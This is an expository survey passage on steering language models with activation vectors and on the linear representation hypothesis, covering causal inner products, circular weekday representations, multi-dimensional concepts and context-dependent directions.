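A vector that works on average can still shift the model's answers the wrong way on individual inputs. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One question, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To get a vector for each dataset, Braun ran 250 questions twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences between the two activations at layer 13. Braun then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the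 change in the log-odds of the desired answer over the other.

The vectors had the intended effect on average, but they had the opposite effect on about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, the average shift of 2.1 to 3.2 multiplied the odds of the desired answer by 8 to 23, depending on the format of the training prompts. In the six least steerable datasets, the vectors had the opposite effect on about half the inputs.

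A vector that raises the odds of one answer letter regardless of the answer's meaning would produce a share of one half. If that letter is always (A), and (A) is the desired answer to half the questions, the vector moves the other half the wrong way. Braun notes that Tan and colleagues had already traced part of the unreliability to models' bias towards particular answer tokens.

Two properties of a dataset's training activations predicted that steering would produce larger shifts and move fewer inputs the wrong way. One was greater separation between the two classes, measured as d′ along the difference of means. The other was closer agreement among the pairs, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector.

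Agreement also affects the length of the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences are equally long, this ratio is 1 divided by their average cosine similarity with the steering vector, so ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to similarities of 0.5 and 0.25.

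Braun added each vector at its original length, and vectors from consistent pairs were longer, so they also changed the activations more. Part of the difference in average shift may therefore come from length alone. Length is less likely to explain the inputs that move the wrong way, since a longer vector mostly enlarges an effect without reversing it.

Braun also found that discriminant analysis and logistic regression separated the classes almost completely even in a less steerable dataset, where the classes overlapped along the difference of means. This is weak evidence that a concept can be easy to detect but hard to steer, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate that many points whatever their labels. AxBench provides better evidence, because its linear probes were among the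 best detectors but steered poorly.

Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique. Braun wrote the training prompts in seven formats, some with an added instruction or five worked examples. The vectors from different formats steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured separation as

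S = ‖Δ‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where Δ is the difference of means and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the two classes. S had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the average change in log-odds per unit of steering strength. It therefore accounts for a little over half the variance. Agreement among the pairs did nearly as well. A longer Δ raises S and also pushes harder, so length may explain part of this correlation too.

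In artificial data with a known true direction, S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched it. Sampling error alone would produce a similar correlation. With 250 examples per class, the squared cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.71 when S = 0.01 and 0.96 when S = 0.1. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their results are correlations and don't show that the model uses the separation.

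### Splitting a concept vector

Steering can also damage the text. In May 2026, Acharya and colleagues tested which part of a concept vector causes the damage. They took two parts of each word-level concept vector, using the principal directions of the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per token. One part lay along the 10% of these directions with the highest variance, and the other along the 10% with the lowest. They added each part separately at four layers and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity doubles when the typical probability the model gives to the actual next token halves.

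In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between the two average rises, measured in standard deviations. It is positive if the high-variance part did more damage.

| Model | Steering strength | High-variance part | Low-variance part | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | +383% | +223% | 1.80 |
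| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | +11% | +13% | −0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +18,000% | +59,000% | −0.32 |

The high-variance part did more damage in three of the five models. The differences in the last two rows are not significant, though at a strength of 20 the low-variance part clearly did more damage in Qwen. The largest effect, 1.80, occurred at a strength where both parts more than tripled the perplexity. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing the results for all of them.

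The asymmetry is partly to be expected from how the model computes its output. Adding δ to the final activation changes the score of token y by δ·γ_y, where γ_y is the token's output vector. These changes differ most between tokens when δ lies along a high-variance direction, so a random vector split in the same way would probably show a similar asymmetry. The experiment is more useful for finding a less disruptive way to steer than for deciding whether the model uses a concept.

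### Reading and steering at the final layer

The effect of a direction on the output can be calculated at the final layer, where the model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(a·γ_y). Here a is the final activation and γ_y is the token's unembedding vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used this formula in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* to connect reading a concept with steering it.

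They define a concept by counterfactual word pairs, which differ only in that concept, such as king/queen and man/woman. The concept has a reading direction g if the differences between the output vectors of all such pairs are parallel to g. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = a·(γ_queen − γ_king),

which is proportional to a·g. The score on g therefore determines the model's choice between the two words. A probe could also pick up a correlated property, for example if French texts were mostly about men, but the word pairs leave such correlations out.

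The steering direction ℓ comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding ℓ should change the gender of the next word but not any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is French. This requires ℓ·g > 0, where g is the reading direction for gender, and ℓ·h = 0 for the reading direction h of each of those other concepts. In the terms used earlier, g is a filter and ℓ is a pattern.

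Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with these output vectors:

king (−1.6, −0.8), queen (0.4, −0.8), roi (−0.4, 0.8), reine (1.6, 0.8).

The reading direction for gender is (1, 0), and the one for French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1.2. Adding (1, −0.75) instead has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

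To find ℓ from g, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing that a random word is French doesn't help to guess its gender. One inner product that fits is

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The steering direction is then

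ℓ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g.

In the example, Cov(γ) = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (1, −0.75), as required. The two reading directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 but a causal inner product of zero. The assumptions leave d numbers free, so other inner products would satisfy them too. Park and colleagues set all d numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

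"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Word pairs for 26 of them lined up with a common direction better than random pairs did, and the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", adding enough of the steering direction for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the same direction in similar contexts hardly changed the log-odds of "King" over "king".

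The rise of "queen" follows partly from the formula. Since ℓ·g = gᵀCov(γ)⁻¹g is always positive, adding ℓ must favour the female word in any pair whose difference is parallel to g. Beyond this, the experiment shows that real word pairs are close enough to parallel and that adding ℓ barely changes the unrelated concepts.

Park and colleagues' formula uses the whole vocabulary, although only a few tokens are plausible at any point in a text. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes dual steering, which adapts to the current prediction. It takes the average of the tokens' output vectors γ, weighted by their current probabilities P, and adds a probe's weights β, scaled by t, to this average rather than to the activation. It then finds the activation that gives the new average. For a small step, this changes the activation by t Cov_P(γ)⁻¹β, which is the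 earlier formula with each token weighted by its probability.

Park, Nief and colleagues proved that dual steering finds the activation that changes the model's predictions least, measured by KL divergence, among all activations with a given probe score. They tried to make Gemma-3-4B continue "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" with a third-person verb. Adding the probe's weights to the activation shifted much of the probability to the word "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability straight from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains".

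### Limits of the theory

Word pairs can't define every concept. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no single word makes a statement untruthful. They also object that king/queen could stand for gender, words starting with k and q, or neighbouring playing cards, though this problem is less serious because other pairs such as man/woman rule out the last two. Instead of word pairs, they use contrasting prompts, scaling the activation differences to length 1 and adding them up. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to concepts like "is an animal", which have no natural opposite.

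The proofs also apply only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. Earlier activations pass through non-linear layers before they reach the output. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address intermediate layers.

Their evidence for the causal inner product is also weaker than it looks. Most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this would happen anyway. Random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Whitening the output vectors with the inverse square root of Cov(γ), which turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product, also tends to make them nearly perpendicular. After whitening, "joy" and "sadness" were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random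 objects showed the same pattern, as did concepts in an unembedding matrix with random weights.

Park and colleagues also found that the directions for related concepts were not perpendicular. Shared words can produce some of this overlap, even without meaningful structure. For example, the steps from "walk" to "walking" and from "walk" to "walked" both subtract the vector for "walk". Even if all three word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the two steps would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

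Acharya and colleagues tested whether the covariance's particular directions matter. They used the covariance to carry concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models, then repeated the procedure with a fake covariance that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The real covariance did better than a plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the fake one in 51.0%. The causal inner product gave no measurable advantage in this one application. *When Language Representations Interact* reports more favourable evidence from 28 bilingual contrasts in three models, where language concepts were largely separable under the causal inner product. That result would be more convincing with the same kind of random control.

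### Angles depend on the coordinates

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, each dot product a·γ_y stays the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between reading directions can change. In the four-word example, a suitable A turns the 53° angle between gender and French into a right angle. Park and colleagues point out that training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine the angles.

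In September 2026, Yao, Li and Liu argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the changes of coordinates they treat as irrelevant. A claim that some activations vary only within a two-dimensional subspace still holds after any invertible linear map. A claim about cosine similarities or principal components still holds after rotations and uniform rescaling, but not after unequal stretching. A claim about the length of a steering vector doesn't hold even after uniform rescaling.

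Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has particular coordinates and that the angles in them are facts about that model. But they want evidence that the angles recur across seeds and training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion from them. They also think that stating the inner product makes the dispute between Park and colleagues and their critics more precise, because the two sides can then ask which inner product supports the claim that concepts are perpendicular.

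The interventions also differ in how much they depend on the coordinates. Adding a difference of means has the same effect in any coordinates, because the vector transforms as the activations do. The effect of removing a component by perpendicular projection can change with the coordinates, because the score a·v uses the ordinary dot product. An alternative is to compute the score with a filter f and subtract it along a pattern p, where f·p = 1. This edit, a − (f·a)p, has the same effect in any linear coordinates, and LEACE has this form apart from its centring step.

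## When is one direction not enough?

The interventions in the last section rely on a concept being a single score that researchers can raise, lower or remove. But a concept's values may form a shape that doesn't fit on a line, or there may be too many of them. The direction may differ from one context to another, or opposite changes may have the same effect. And if a relation is rare in the training data, the network may not encode it linearly at all.

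### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar decoder vectors and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle of days, another a circle of months and a third a circle of 20th-century years.

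The days of the week show why one direction can't represent such a concept. If we number the days from Monday = 0 and place day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), its score on a unit vector at angle φ is cos(2πk/7 − φ). The table gives the scores for two directions.

| Direction | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Monday (0°) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
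| Most even spread (12.9°) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The first direction can't distinguish Thursday from Friday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Tuesday from Sunday. The second gives each day a different value, and no other direction keeps the closest pair further apart. But Wednesday and Saturday, which are 1.95 apart on the circle, are only 0.43 apart along this direction. That is half the distance of 0.87 between neighbouring days on the circle.

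Every other direction has the same problem. The scores of days j and k differ by

2 × |sin(π(j + k)/7 − φ)| × |sin(π(j − k)/7)|.

The first sine is zero for some pairs of days at seven values of φ, spaced 25.7° apart, so every direction is within 12.9° of one of these values. At each value, the pairs with equal scores include two days that are three days apart in the week. For any direction, some pair of days that far apart therefore has scores that differ by at most 2 × 0.22 × 0.97 = 0.43.

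One direction is still enough to detect a single day. For example, only Monday scores above 0.8 on the first direction. A direction can also separate the weekend from the other days. But no single direction and threshold can separate Monday and Thursday from the rest, because a straight line cuts the circle into two arcs, and any arc that contains both Monday and Thursday also contains the days between them.

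Whether the circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. The definition in the first section allows W to have two rows, one for each coordinate, so the days count as linearly represented. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in this sense and dispute only the claim that one dimension is enough.

They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

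A model may also use the circle for only part of a calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but doesn't compute "six months after August" by moving around it. The model adds 6 and 8 with its mechanism for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. This result is compatible with the earlier interventions if the circle only supplies the starting month.

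Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix and use it to add and subtract. A simple helix circles an axis while advancing along it. A number's position along the axis gives its size, and if the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, the number's position around the circle gives its last digit. One direction can put the numbers in order, but reading the last digit takes two more dimensions.

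### A ring or seven points?

If seven points lie on a circle, the positions between them may also have meaning. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through average activations and steered along them. Distances along the curves matched distances between the model's predictions. The researchers argue that steering requires "finding the right geometry" and not just the right direction.

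Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the circle near the end of the network, the predictions changed smoothly. When they moved it at layer 2, which leaves many layers to process the change, the predictions changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly between days.

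Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. They reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

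For prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps either.

This is good evidence that the model has seven separate states and no continuous weekday variable. The step pattern is less conclusive than the other tests, because part of it comes from the output scores for the names of the days. Days are also discrete, so a concept like colour could behave differently.

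### Concepts with many values

A plane can hold seven well-separated values, but the gaps shrink as more are added. If K values are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each value scores only 1 − cos(360°/K) higher on its own direction than its neighbours do. That margin is 0.38 for 7 values and 0.012 for 40, so with 40 a little noise makes neighbours indistinguishable. Placing all K values equally far apart takes K − 1 dimensions.

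Speaker identity in HuBERT is an extreme case. The speaker subspace estimated with LEACE from 40 people worked poorly for new voices, so Naowarat and colleagues estimated it again from 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, up to HuBERT's full 768. In the table, purity and interference refer to phones, and all figures are percentages.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
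|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Best case | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

The average activations of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, so a small subspace can capture the differences among them. New speakers also differ in other ways, and each added dimension captures some of these differences. But later dimensions separate speakers less and less, and phones also vary along them. Going from 200 to 400 dimensions lowers leakage by 7 points and purity by 29.

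As the speaker subspace grows, interference stays low long after purity has fallen, because HuBERT encodes phones redundantly. At 400 dimensions, a probe identifies 55% of phones from inside the subspace and 85% from outside it. Removing a large subspace can therefore hide the speaker with little harm to speech recognition, but no subspace in this table isolates the speaker well.

Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty for faces and the world's languages, since any dataset contains only a sample of the possible values. Concepts with a fixed list of values can be much easier. The researchers cite earlier work in which some linguistic concepts needed fewer dimensions than they had values, as the days of the week do.

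### Directions that change with context

Context can affect a concept's score without changing its direction. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Each day's activations were widely scattered across excerpts, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven versions reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. In such a case, the direction from Monday to Tuesday stays about the same, and only the threshold between them has to move.

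The problem is worse if the concept's direction changes with context. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations of legal texts and (0, 1) to those of recipes. With equal numbers of both, the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45° from each direction. If the concept instead adds (1, 0) for legal texts and (−1, 0) for recipes, the difference of means is zero.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, designed a steering method for cases where one direction is not enough. Adding the difference of means moves every activation by the same vector, which is appropriate if the two classes have the same shape. Their method instead divides each class into clusters, matches the clusters of one class with those of the other, and moves each activation by a weighted mix of the shifts for nearby clusters. This steered models more effectively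 than a single vector. The clusters are weak evidence that a concept has several directions, because the k-means algorithm used to find them will divide even one round cloud of points. The better steering is stronger evidence, although the method also has many more parameters to fit.

The direction for a property seems to change more in AlphaEarth, a Google model that uses satellite data to describe each place on Earth with 64 numbers. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) trained linear probes to predict properties like rainfall and elevation in the United States from these numbers. They trained one probe per property on the whole country and others on small neighbourhoods of 100 points. The national probes explained 84% of the variance in rainfall and 98% in elevation. But the cosine similarity between the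 local and national directions averaged 0.14 for rainfall and 0.36 for elevation, compared with 0.10 for random directions.

Rahman and colleagues offer two explanations. The space may be curved, so the direction for rainfall changes from place to place, or the local probes may reflect local correlations. Local correlations probably explain much of the result. A probe's weights are a filter, which changes whenever the correlations among other properties change, even if the concept's own pattern doesn't. The local estimates must also be noisy, because an unpenalised regression with 64 weights and 100 examples would explain about 65% of the variance in pure noise. If a single direction explains 98% of the variance in elevation across a country, one direction is enough to read elevation for most purposes. Comparing patterns between regions would better test whether the concept's own direction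 changes.

Training can change a direction too. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared mathematics problems with trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the best layer, a single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00 both before and after training. But the directions found before and after had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, with the lowest similarity near layer 15. A direction estimated before training should therefore be estimated again afterwards. The direction may not represent "reasoning" at all, because word counts alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.99.

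Some apparent changes between layers come from the estimation method. Engels and colleagues fitted two planes for the days of the week at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, one directly from labelled prompts and one from the group of autoencoder latents. Moving the layer 8 activation to another day in the first plane put that day's answer 2.58 ahead of the original answer in log-odds, and doing the same in the second plane put it 2.01 ahead. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the first had almost no effect, but the second put the new answer 2.32 ahead. Layer 6 evidently had a usable plane in nearly the same place, and fitting to labelled prompts had failed to recover it.

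### Opposite pushes with the same effect

If a network's response depends on whether a single score passes a threshold, pushing its activations in opposite directions can't trigger the response both times. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test of this. Researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", one at a time to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model never reported one when they added nothing. It reported one in at least 32% of trials for 242 of the concepts, and less often for the other 258.

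The researchers then took pairs of concepts A and B from the same group and added A − B in one run and B − A in another. If detection depended only on a single direction v, the first would change the score by (A − B)·v and the second by the negative of that amount, so at most one could push the score over the threshold. Yet both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs from the easily detected group and 3.2% of pairs from the other group.

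This rules out only a single direction with a single threshold. One direction would still be enough if the model reacted to scores above 2 and to scores below −2. A second experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers split each concept vector into a part along the difference between the two groups' means and a remainder. For easily detected concepts, replacing the first part with that of a concept from the other group reduced detection from 66% to 39%. Replacing the remainder instead reduced it to 44%, so both parts matter.

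According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, many internal features each respond to pushes along their own direction and suppress later features that promote the answer "no". The opposite directions A − B and B − A can therefore both trigger detection, through different features. Detection roughly means that something is unusual, and an activation can be unusual in many directions.

### Relations that are rare in the training data

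Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some factual relations have a linear form and others don't. In their study, a relation such as "capital of" is linear if one matrix W and one vector b turn the activation s for a subject, like France, into the activation o from which the model predicts the object, Paris:

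o ≈ Ws + b.

This is a weaker requirement than a single direction, which would need the same offset b for every country and no W. A relation that fails this test should therefore also fail the stricter one, unless the estimate of W from eight examples is poor.

Each of 25 relations was scored by how often the model named the intended new object after the map was used to edit the subject's activation. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, relations whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average had nearly perfect scores at any stage of training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some rarer relations also had a linear form.

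Rare relations may lack good linear maps for reasons other than the model's failure to learn them. Lee and colleagues point to an earlier finding that the relation between companies and their chief executives lacked a good linear map even though the model had learned it well. Rarity may not be the cause either, since common relations may also be simpler. Merullo and colleagues suggest changing the training data to reach particular frequencies, which would directly test whether frequency is the cause.

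### Would a different concept have a direction?

If a concept has no direction, defenders of linear representation can argue that researchers chose the wrong concept and that the network uses several simpler ones, each with its own direction. This was true of OthelloGPT, where relabelling black and white stones as "mine" and "yours" made a linear probe almost perfect. But defenders can make this argument after any failure to find a direction, so it needs independent evidence.

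Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives the reply a precise form. A concept is a list of simpler attributes, and each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An activation a belongs to the concept if

a·d_m ≥ τ_m for every attribute m on the list.

The concept "bird", for example, might require high scores for both "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Each condition is met on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and the concept is the region where all the conditions are met.

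Enough flat boundaries can enclose almost any region that has no dents or holes, so a good fit means little unless someone fixes the attributes beforehand. Xiong had GPT-4o list the attributes, which at least keeps them independent of the activations. A list of conditions that must all hold also can't describe the two-sign result, where either a high or a low score is enough but a middling one isn't.

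Engels and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a concept with several dimensions is really several concepts. The concept is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never present together, such as breeds of dog. The two coordinates of the weekday circle fail the independence test. Even in the rotation that makes them most independent, one coordinate gives 1.95 bits of information about the other, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify one of seven days.

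A defender could instead treat the days as seven separate concepts, packed into a plane like the five features on a pentagon in the first section. Gupta and colleagues found that nothing meaningful seems to lie between the days, which supports this view. They also cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements, which could explain why the days appear in calendar order.

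The table lists observations that would help to decide such cases.

| Test | If the concept was badly chosen | If it needs several dimensions or a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for simpler concepts chosen in advance | A linear probe reads each of them | No such set of concepts accounts for the values |
| Change one coordinate and keep the others | The result is another valid combination | The result may match no value |
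| Compare the coordinates over many inputs | They are independent or never occur together | Each restricts the others |
| Look between the known values | Nothing meaningful lies there | Real inputs lie there and the output changes to match |

In the second test, Monday starts at (1, 0), and changing only its first coordinate to Wednesday's value moves it to (−0.22, 0), near the centre of the circle and far from every day. But changing only a city's latitude gives another possible place. Researchers should also run the first test on an untrained copy of the network, as with any flexible search.

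The days of the week give mixed results. Their coordinates restrict each other, which suggests one two-dimensional concept, but the gaps between the days appear to be empty, which suggests seven separate concepts. A concept with real intermediate values would be a fairer test of the last row, and Gupta and colleagues propose colour.
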